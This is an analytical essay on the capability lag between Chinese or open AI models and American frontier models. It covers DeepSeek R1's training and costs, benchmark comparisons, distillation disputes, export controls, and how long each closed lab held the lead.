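V3, a conventional model trained mostly to predict text, came out on 26 December 2024, according to Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. In DeepSeek's own tests it beat the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on GPQA-Diamond by 59% to 50%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65%. Cloutier and colleagues later reran the old models on four tests from the period and scored V3 at 94.1 and GPT-4o at 95.5. They count this as a match, which makes the lag about seven months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote at the time in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 came close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older.

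By then OpenAI had released o1-preview (12 September 2024), a *reasoning model*, which writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explain how the company trained it. They started from V3's base model and used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in mathematics, coding or logic, and a program checked the answers. The training algorithm then compared each answer with the other 15:

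advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16 answers) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards.

Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write answers with a positive advantage. If all 16 answers are wrong, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. In Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, Ege Erdil says he thinks most of the difficulty is in getting a good base model.

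DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero purely in this way. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The company then added rounds of training to make the final R1's reasoning readable and improve its general answers.

The next table compares R1 with V3 and with the version of o1 that OpenAI dated 17 December 2024:

| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
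| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 90.2% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2% | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real code) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| DROP (reading) | 91.6 | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 88.5% | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
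| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 scores higher than o1 on five of the ten tests and lower on the other five. Erdil counts six of eleven for o1, because DeepSeek lists Codeforces twice, as a rating and as a percentile. R1's leads are narrow, while o1 is well ahead on factual questions and on editing code. Reinforcement learning helped most in mathematics and contest programming, where a program can check every answer. DeepSeek used little of it on software engineering because each check took too long, and acknowledges that R1 was not a huge improvement over V3 there. R1 could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator.

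DeepSeek chose these tests and ran R1 on them itself. It copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. DeepSeek also removed training texts that shared ten-word sequences with the test questions, but it concedes that this filter would miss paraphrased questions. Patel and colleagues claim that DeepSeek left out the tests on which R1 did not lead. The table includes some such tests, though DeepSeek may still have left out other bad results.

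### The updates, and three dates for matching o1

DeepSeek updated R1 in late May 2025. According to company figures reported in VentureBeat's *DeepSeek R1-0528 arrives in powerful open source challenge to OpenAI o3*, the model's score on the 2025 AIME rose from 70% to 87.5%, and its token use per question rose from 12,000 to about 23,000. The Decoder reports that the update raised R1 from 60 to 68 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index of the time. That put it two points behind OpenAI's o3, which scored 70 and was then six weeks old. The January version of R1 had been two points behind o3's predecessor, o1, which scored 62.

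DeepSeek V3.1 followed in August. It was probably still behind in software engineering compared with Claude Opus 4, then three months old, since CAISI placed Kimi K2 Thinking, which is slightly stronger than V3.1, below Opus 4. V3.2 came out on 1 December 2025.

A single DeepSeek release establishes little about the lag, because the date an open model matched o1 depends on the test. On AIME, R1 drew level in January 2025 with a version of o1 that was five weeks old. Cloutier and colleagues combined several popular tests from that period and put the January R1 12.1 points behind, on a scale where the best model of the period scores 100. In their results, the May update of R1 was the first open model to close the gap, eight and a half months after o1-preview. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that no open model had matched o1 on WeirdML's unusual machine-learning tasks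 after eleven months.

All three answers can be right because they concern different tests. A release can show when an open model first matched a particular closed model on a particular test, but not how far DeepSeek, let alone open models generally, lagged overall. Any estimate of a general lag depends on how much weight each test is given.

### The $6 million figure

R1 set off a fall of about 17% in Nvidia's share price, and the most repeated number in the news coverage was a training cost of $6 million. That figure comes from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and covers V3, not R1. DeepSeek used 2.664 million chip-hours to train V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, 119,000 to extend the length of text it could handle, and 5,000 for post-training. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. The total excludes the cost of earlier research and experiments,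 as DeepSeek noted in the report.

Many people suspected that DeepSeek had understated even this narrow cost. Erdil checked it by estimating the training compute. Six operations times 37 billion active parameters times 14.8 trillion tokens gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips could have done more than four times as much in the 55 days the run took, so a utilisation of about 23% is enough to explain the reported cost. Erdil instead finds the cost surprisingly high. He thinks the chips spent a lot of their time sending data to one another, because V3 spreads its many specialised parts over different chips.

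A comparison with Llama 3.1 405B also makes the figure plausible. Willison, in *DeepSeek v3*, notes that Meta used 30.8 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3, to train Llama on 15 trillion tokens. Llama also has 11 times as many active parameters. Most of the saving therefore seems to come from using fewer parameters at a time, and the hard part was getting a strong model out of so few.

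R1 needed surprisingly little additional compute. In January 2025 Patel and colleagues took DeepSeek's silence about R1's compute as a sign that it had something to hide. Erdil estimated the additional cost at about $1 million. In September 2025 DeepSeek published its own figure, $294,000, alongside the peer-reviewed version of the paper, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. R1-Zero accounts for $202,000 of that. Erdil had guessed that the model wrote 65,536 answers per training step, but the true number was 512. Even so, his estimate was only about three times too high, presumably because DeepSeek's chips did much less arithmetic per hour in this stage than he assumed. Outsiders cannot audit DeepSeek's chip-hours, but the figures are consistent with the training set-up it describes.

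Building a company that can train such a model costs far more than a single training run. Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips, shared with High-Flyer, and that its servers cost about $1.6 billion. Amodei values the chips at around $1 billion, but he uses the same reported number of chips, so the two estimates are not independent. He also sells a competing product and argues in the same essay for stricter export controls, but he is surely right that people were comparing DeepSeek's cost for one training run with the whole budgets of American companies. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. V3 was perhaps five or ten times cheaper, but it came a year or so later and had somewhat weaker results. Amodei estimates that training costs for a given ability fall about fourfold a year, which would explain most of the difference.

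*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 three American security agencies alleged that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of American models, and that this let it understate V3's cost at $5.6 million. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. If they are true, DeepSeek's chip-hours could still be accurate, but a rival would have done part of the work behind V3.

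### Does a gap close fastest just after a new method appears?

Open models took 14 to 16 months to match GPT-4, but DeepSeek released R1 little more than four months after o1-preview. Amodei attributes the speed to a temporary "crossover point". Developers had just begun to use reinforcement learning for reasoning, and every company was spending little on it. Spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so any company with a strong base model could get good results. He expected this to end as the leaders raised their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars.

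The costs fit his account. Much of GPT-4's advantage came from an enormous training run, so a follower had to pay for a similar one, as Meta did, or train more efficiently, as DeepSeek did. The advantage of o1 came from an extra stage of training, and DeepSeek's version of that stage cost about 5% as much as V3.

GPT-4 and o1 are poor cases to compare, though, because so much else changed in between. By 2025 there were more followers, with more experience, and some could train on the leaders' outputs. Comparing DeepSeek with itself is better. It matched GPT-4o, a conventional model, after about seven months. On AIME it drew level with the new kind of model in a little over four months, counting from o1-preview's release. But on Cloutier and colleagues' broader set of tests, DeepSeek took eight and a half months to match o1-preview, longer than it took to match GPT-4o. The fast catch-up seems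 real for mathematics and contest programming, which the new method trained directly and where answers are easy to check, but there is little sign of it elsewhere.

If this account is right, the gap should widen again once the leaders spend more on the new method. Patel and colleagues and Amodei both expected this in early 2025. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) similarly argues that companies with hundreds of thousands of chips could use DeepSeek's discoveries to train even stronger models. The gap did grow. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks it was smallest around January 2025, and by December V3.2 was 7.5 months behind on ECI. Amodei was wrong to expect that only a few companies would keep producing good reasoning models. By August, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai each had one as good as DeepSeek's, though none had caught up with the leaders.

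Cloutier and colleagues interpret the same history more optimistically for the followers. In their view, a leading company finds a new method and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up, taking half as long each round. Their third round began in November 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5, which made long coding jobs by AI agents reliable. Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5's score in 4.8 months, compared with 8.5 months in the previous round. But GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on their tests, and an open model took six months to pass it. Going from 8.5 to six months is an improvement but well short of a halving, and three rounds are not many to base a trend on.

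All of these stories are also about followers that succeeded. Meta was the leading open developer in 2024 and had far more chips than DeepSeek, but its Llama 4 Maverick, released in spring 2025, was disappointing. Anyone who predicted Meta's progress from R1's example would have been badly wrong. The stories also necessarily leave out capabilities that no follower has matched yet, so they make catching up look quicker and more certain than it is.

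### Three releases in the summer of 2026

When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, it claimed coding ability close to that of Claude Opus 4.8, but CAISI placed the model level with the six-month-old GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues also matched it to GPT-5.2, using different tests chosen for long agent tasks. Because the two groups agree, the six-month estimate is fairly trustworthy. Customers may not care much about the difference. Osmonbekov quotes the co-founder of Larridin, a firm that tracks how companies use AI, as saying that GLM-5.2 and two Kimi models handle around 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American models. The American models kept an advantage on the most complex tasks.

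Moonshot announced Kimi K3 a month later, on 16 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open model yet, almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Those three models were one to seven weeks old. Independent tests supported part of the claim. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that K3 led every model on a test of automating work across business software.

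Moonshot's selection was lopsided, as scaling01 points out. Of the 35 benchmarks, 24 tested vision or agent tasks. None tested long documents or cyber skills, where K3 later proved well behind, and none was a serious test of mathematics. K3's lag depends heavily on which tests one looks at:

| Measure | First closed model at K3's level | K3's lag on 16 July |
|---|---|---|
| Arena ranking for web pages | none | none |
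| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Claude Fable 5 | 1.2 months |
| Preliminary ECI (scaling01) | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 months |
| FrontierMath | GPT-5.2 Pro or an earlier model | 7 months or more |

A blogger calculated the ECI figure within days of the release from a mixture of Epoch's test results and Moonshot's. Moonshot's results probably overstate K3's ability, so the true lag may be longer. Raschka's figure from another broad index is shorter, at 95 days. In any case, K3 was months behind on the general indices that use IRT, and the claims of parity were based on the kinds of work that Moonshot had emphasised.

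Even where K3 matched the leaders, that may not mean much in practice. Cloutier and colleagues still use Fable 5 for their daily work, although K3 may be ahead of it on their own composite score. They say this is partly because Anthropic has built better products around its model.

In August, Anthropic reported that a competitor's model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was about level with the four-month-old Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, the most striking claim of parity made for GLM-5.3. This seems to conflict with the idea that only new methods needing little compute spread quickly, because scaling01 cites rumours that Mythos Preview is exceptionally large, with about ten trillion parameters. Either Z.ai found a way to reach the same skill with less compute, or the benchmark measures only part of what Mythos Preview can do. Epoch AI's wider set of cyber tests supports the second explanation, since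 it put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

Epoch AI also tested GLM-5.3 outside a benchmark and reported the results on 29 October. It gave the model security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. An attacker can use such a fix to locate the flaw and exploit it before people update. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases of the browser at roughly $1,000 apiece, each needing a single click from the victim. Starting from a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw. The test also doesn't measure the lag, because it doesn't establish when a closed model could first have done the same.

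By 26 November the best open model was K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It trailed the frontier by 86 days on the Progress Index, a little less than K3 had at its release.

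## Studies of how followers catch up, and whether they could without a leader to follow

Every published estimate of the lag covers a period when followers could question the leader's models, read about its methods and rent the same kinds of chips. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate China's homegrown capabilities (domestic chips, talent and data) from those it gets from the United States, for example through smuggled chips, espionage and training on American models' outputs. In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese models are about 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow.

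How far to trust the larger figure depends on how much each channel helps. Epoch AI points out that a technique shortens the lag only if it helps followers more than leaders. If a better algorithm doubles what everyone's chips can do, a company with a tenth of the chips is still as far behind as before.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Reaching a given level of ability takes less compute each year, because developers keep improving their algorithms and data. *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* (Hampton, 2025) cites research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Epoch AI which found that the compute needed to train a language model to a set level halved every eight to nine months between 2012 and 2023. That is a fall by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 a year. Epoch AI has also estimated a factor of about six a year, and the Technical Governance Team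 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, has estimated 16 to 60.

Part of the spread arises because the rates measure different things. A frontier rate measures how much improved methods add to the leaders' newest runs. A catch-up rate compares the first model to reach some level with the later model that reached it using the least compute. The catch-up rate is higher because the first developer to reach a level does not know the most efficient method and often succeeds by using more compute. Many companies then try to match it, and the calculation picks the one that did so with the least. They can also train on the first model's outputs, and the compute behind those outputs does not appear in their totals. A leader can't save compute this way because it has no stronger model to learn from.

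By Epoch's compute estimates, DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 after 14 months with a twentieth of the compute, which implies that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 13 a year. Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 in under six months with an eleventh of the compute, which implies a factor of well over 100 a year. Algorithms surely do not improve that fast, so either Moonshot, Kimi's developer, had other help or Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5 is too high.

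A follower with less compute than the leader can wait until the cost has fallen far enough:

wait in months = 12 × ln(leader's compute / follower's compute) / ln(yearly rate).

| Yearly rate | Wait with a tenth of the compute | Wait with a sixteenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 months | 30 months |
| 6 | 15 months | 19 months |
| 16 | 10 months | 12 months |
| 60 | 7 months | 8 months |

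Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and only the highest rate can explain a lag that short. Followers also buy more chips every year, which shortens the lag, but at the lower rates they must still be getting other help.

### Distillation

The dispute between America and China is about distilling a rival's model. A developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions, records the answers and any reasoning it can see, and trains its own model to imitate them. Companies often distil their own models too, to make smaller, cheaper versions.

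This is cheap because a follower can skip most of the leader's failed attempts. American companies now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In one study, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model.

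Epoch AI tried to express such gains as savings in compute. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the models reached scores on GPQA-Diamond that would otherwise have taken several times more pre-training compute. On the MATH benchmark, the saving was a factor of hundreds or more. The difference suggests that distillation saves far more compute on narrow skills than on broad ability. For broad ability, Epoch cites Olmo 3, an open American model that beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold.

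### What the American companies detected, and the replies

In the most detailed early report, which Toner (2026) described in testimony to the US Senate, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them and focused on coding by AI agents, according to ChinaTalk. Just Security reports that OpenAI told Congress DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and hid their access behind third-party routers.

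The numbers in Anthropic's September report were much larger. Five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, and Alibaba alone exchanged 151 million in three months. The three American security agencies that accused DeepSeek that month also named five other Chinese companies in their advisory, which Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises. The companies pooled premium accounts and bought access through grey-market resellers. By mid-2026, Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

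China's commerce ministry denied the charge and said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. In at least one reported case, the American company Thinking Machines used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data, according to a claim cited in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Chinese officials also defend distillation as a standard technique. At a meeting in July they told American officials they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no commitments, as The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) likewise calls the technique widely accepted in the industry.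 Some leading Chinese developers deny that their progress depends on distillation.

In July ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not distil other companies' models, and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. He thought distillation could close the gap but would make it hard to overtake the leaders. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* also mentions a report that ByteDance wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. ByteDance has more money than most of its Chinese rivals, so if it falls well behind them without distilling, distillation probably helped them a lot.

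### How much distillation contributes

The number of messages doesn't measure how much the followers learned from them. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open models, calls the impact of the campaigns in Anthropic's first report "very mixed" in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* A developer at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils from other models, argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that distilled data mostly helps get training started, and that the big gains come later from reinforcement learning. Epoch similarly expects followers to need their own reinforcement learning.

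Examples from a stronger model can still help a follower a lot. Reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds, and the examples can bring it to that point. This does not take much data. According to Epoch, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

Kimi K3's results are indirect evidence on whether followers need a leader. It did well on general tests and badly on building exploits, a task American developers block for ordinary users. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot trained it largely on Claude's outputs, which would contain little about advanced attacks. GLM-5.3 is hard to explain this way. It came out a month later and roughly matched Mythos Preview on the same exploit test, although Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Probably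 either Z.ai developed much of this skill itself or the model learned it from ordinary coding data. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a model trained on harmless coding and defensive security outputs may pick up skills that also help with attacks.

### Published methods, suppliers and staff

Followers can also copy methods. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Followers also benefit from learning that something works, because they then know the effort is worth making. But even a follower that understood a new method the day it was released would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level, so at most the last stages of its training could have drawn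 on Fable 5.1.

Leaders also copy followers, and open models make this easy. Osmonbekov quotes an analyst who credits Chinese companies with a roughly tenfold cut in the computation needed for attention, the part of a model that relates each piece of text to the rest. If the analyst is right, American companies can use the same methods on their larger stocks of chips.

Shared suppliers probably help followers more clearly. Developers buy datasets and *RL environments*, simulated workplaces or coding projects in which a model can practise. Leaders pay a premium for new ones, and months later the suppliers often sell them more widely at a much lower price. In a hypothetical example from ChinaTalk, a company that waits pays a tenth of the price and gets the same training results. Nobody seems to have measured how many months this saves followers. The Zyphra developer thinks Chinese experts could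 supply equally good data, and that Chinese companies distil mainly because distilling is cheaper.

Researchers who move between leading and trailing labs take knowledge with them. Early-career research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, according to Epoch AI. But the balance may be shifting toward China. More than half of the world's top AI researchers did their first degree there, and 80,000 Hours reports that a growing number of them are staying to work.

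### Foreign chips and theft

Access to American chips lets a follower train larger models and run more experiments. In January 2026 the US government approved sales of Nvidia's H200, one of its top chips, to China, but Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off on buying it to protect the domestic chip industry. One network smuggled or tried to smuggle at least $160 million worth of chips, sometimes after replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

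Most of the rented computing power is in Southeast Asia. 80,000 Hours describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. Export controls can work when governments enforce them. After Malaysia began to require export permits for AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

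Theft is the hardest channel to estimate. CNAS (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, lists industrial espionage, chips and distillation as ways China narrows the gap. ChinaTalk mentions stolen secrets and stolen weights but does not estimate the effect of either in months. Unlike the other channels, stealing a model's weights would briefly cut the lag to zero, even for a model the leader had never released, because the thief would have the model itself, though they would still need chips to run it.

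### Can better efficiency make up for a tenfold gap?

Epoch AI considered three ways a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up, including inventing better algorithms and copying the leaders' innovations. It doubts that all three together are enough. A shortage of chips does push researchers towards efficiency, and DeepSeek has produced several notable methods. But companies with plenty of compute developed the Transformer (the design behind current language models) and reasoning models. Copying the leaders' innovations helps, but the leaders can also copy the follower's.

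Only distillation clearly favours the follower. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that it shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several without closing it. If distillation shrinks the gap fourfold, the follower still has an effective deficit of 2.5 times. It can then stay within months of the leaders but not pass them, which is roughly what the capability indices show. Epoch does not rule out a surprise, such as another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models.

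### Thirteen to fourteen months without following

ChinaTalk gets its figure of about 13.5 months by adding China's current lag to what China gains from American advances. The current lag is about seven months, Epoch's average for Chinese models since 2023. For the gain, ChinaTalk relies on the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad, and IFP estimates that this alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP then uses evidence such as DeepSeek's R1 experiments to estimate that distillation recovers half of that lead, about 6.5 months.

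Two growth rates roughly reproduce the 13 months. Compute in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, and better algorithms add about a threefold gain. If followers improve at the same rate from a lower base, their effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and the formula gives 12 × ln(16) / ln(12), or 13.4 months. Each doubling of compute is then worth a little over three months. Distillation's 6.5 months are worth about two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

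The calculation is sensitive to the ratio of 16. A fivefold gap in compute would give a lag of about eight months without distillation, close to the observed seven. The observed lag therefore fits either a 16-fold gap with substantial help from distillation or a fivefold gap with almost none. Microsoft spends four or five times as much as Alibaba, so the smaller ratio could be right, although spending is a rough guide to compute. IFP's estimate depends heavily on the distillation experiments, some of which Epoch also relies on.

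Other estimates agree with IFP's, but they aren't independent enough to settle the question. Hindustan Times quotes Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft as saying the gap could almost double without distillation. That is close to IFP's result, though the article puts the current gap at only three to six months.

ChinaTalk also leaves out some of its own adjustments. It adds two months to the American lead because it thinks American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do. It also suspects that suppliers, theft and published ideas make following a leader worth more than 6.5 months. With these adjustments included, China would be at least 15 or 16 months behind if it had no leader to follow.

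The most serious problem with the 13-month estimate is what "without following" means. If the estimate gives Chinese companies the same gains from better algorithms as American ones, it describes a world without distillation but still with a leader. If followers had to find every improvement themselves, and their algorithms improved by a factor of two a year instead of three, the lag would grow by about two months every year instead of settling at 13 months.

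### If American companies slowed down or delayed releases

ChinaTalk considers two ways the United States might slow down. In one, the government would limit what companies put into development, such as compute or the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute. By IFP's conversion, halving the American companies' compute would set them back about three months, and erasing a lead of six and a half months would take a cut of about three-quarters.

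A freeze on growth would hurt the leaders more than a single cut. If American compute stopped growing and Chinese compute kept quadrupling every year, a 16-fold gap would close in two years. Chinese companies probably could not get chips that quickly, but the example shows that the length of a slowdown matters as much as its depth. The calculation also leaves out a ban on automated research, which could set the leaders back much more once AI systems do a large share of the research.

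Companies could instead keep developing at full speed but delay releasing new models for longer safety tests. ChinaTalk argues that followers would then have to wait longer to learn from each new model, by about the length of the delay, so the true gap would probably stay the same or even widen. It adds that American companies would lose revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese ones.

IFP's figures put limits on how far behind Chinese developers would be if American companies released every new model six months later than they do now. If Chinese developers lost nothing, they would still be 6.5 months behind what American companies had internally, but only half a month behind what was public. If distillation became useless, they would be 13 months behind internally and seven months behind publicly. The second case is ChinaTalk's argument in its strongest form, and it probably overstates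 the effect, because a six-month-old model is still a much better teacher than anything the followers could build alone. The true lag would probably fall between these limits. The public lag would shrink, so an index that counts from release dates would show China catching up while it was falling further behind.

### The restrictions of late 2026

In the second half of 2026 the US government and American companies began to close some of these channels. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation that amounts to theft. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on how foreign data centres rent computing power to Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware. On 16 November the government announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips.

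80,000 Hours expects American chips to make up about two-thirds of China's AI compute at the end of 2027. If the chip rules cut off all of them, China's total compute would fall to a third of what it was, which would add about five months to the lag by IFP's conversion. Enforcement will be less complete than that, and Chinese chips could fill some of the gap. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips, but they are much slower. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin.

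Companies also strengthened their defences against distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI hide most of their models' reasoning because it is especially valuable as training data. In August, researchers found an exploit that let outsiders recover it. OpenAI reports that automated attacks on its hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic now charges for suspicious requests that Claude refuses. By its early figures, the new measures cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99% and may cost the company 5% to 7% of its revenue.

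Even a 99% cut may leave enough messages for distillation. It would reduce the 180 million messages in Anthropic's September report to 1.8 million every five months. If those were as long as MiniMax's exchanges seem to have been, roughly 7,700 tokens each, they would contain about 14 billion tokens, more than three times what it took to distil R1. Copying a current model's skill at long jobs would presumably take more. Anthropic can also count only the collection it detects. Some resellers of Claude access sell their customers' conversations as training data, and buyers of those logs never have to contact Anthropic.

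Hidden reasoning is also less of an obstacle in coding, where followers have relied most on leaders' models, according to ChinaTalk. The model edits files and runs tests on the customer's own computer, so the customer sees every action. A follower can record those actions, check the code by running it, and continue with its own reinforcement learning. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary, and student models trained on the reconstructions improved a lot. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical defences alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its measures.

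The first signs of an effect come from press reports that Tom's Hardware collected in late November. Zhipu had reportedly delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Data centres in Asia had spare capacity, as one would expect if Chinese customers could no longer rent it. DeepSeek was reportedly struggling because American companies hide their models' reasoning. These reports are consistent with one another, but none measures capability. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, two weeks before the new chip limits and too soon to show much effect from the other measures.

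The restrictions should take some time to have a visible effect. On IFP's figures, Chinese developers' existing models are 6.5 months behind, and they would be 13 months behind if the developers relied on their own resources. If distillation stopped completely, the developers would need about six and a half months to match their existing models by themselves, and the lag would grow by a day each day until then. They would also keep what they had already learned. A lag of nine or ten months in the spring of 2027 would suggest that the restrictions were working, but a good Chinese release before then would be little evidence either way.

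### How much of the lag depends on the leader's releases

The best available guess is that the lag would roughly double, from about half a year to about a year, if followers could no longer learn from the leaders' released models. That estimate could be several months too high if the compute gap is smaller than 16-fold, or too low because it covers little besides distillation.

Followers also learn what to build from a leader's releases, and none of these figures captures that. A source told AI Under Heaven that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that China would always be a follower unless it moved from imitation to originality. If OpenAI had kept its first reasoning model secret, DeepSeek would have had less reason to put its scarce chips into R1 when it did. Even without seeing a leader's work, followers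 would still have their own chips and researchers, and whatever they could learn from former employees or spies. But the measured lag of about half a year is for rivals who can see what the leader has made, so it is probably a poor estimate of how far behind they would be on a capability the leader kept secret.

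## The record among closed developers, and the models they have not released

The companies closest behind a leader are usually other closed developers, and Epoch AI's index tracks how close they have been. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and by June 2026 the lead had changed 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. After GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 stayed on top the longest, for just over three months.

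### Who has led

These counts are by model, and a company often overtakes itself. In the edition of the index that Epoch AI published around the start of September 2026, eight of the 17 changes were OpenAI replacing its own best model. The other nine moved the lead to a different company. The release dates in that edition give these leads, up to the ninth change on 9 June 2026:

| Company in the lead | From | Until | Days |
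|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 9 April 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 200 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 180 |

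The race was less open than a median of seven weeks suggests. OpenAI led on 668 of these 831 days, or about 80%, and three of its leads lasted six or seven months.

A long lead can still be narrow. On 5 February 2026, in the middle of OpenAI's last long run, OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.2 points below GPT-5.3 Codex, a gap of about a month of progress. Claude Fable 5 ended the run in June by beating GPT-5.5 Pro by less than a point, far less than the uncertainty in either score. ProPakistani notes that this was Anthropic's first lead since 2024.

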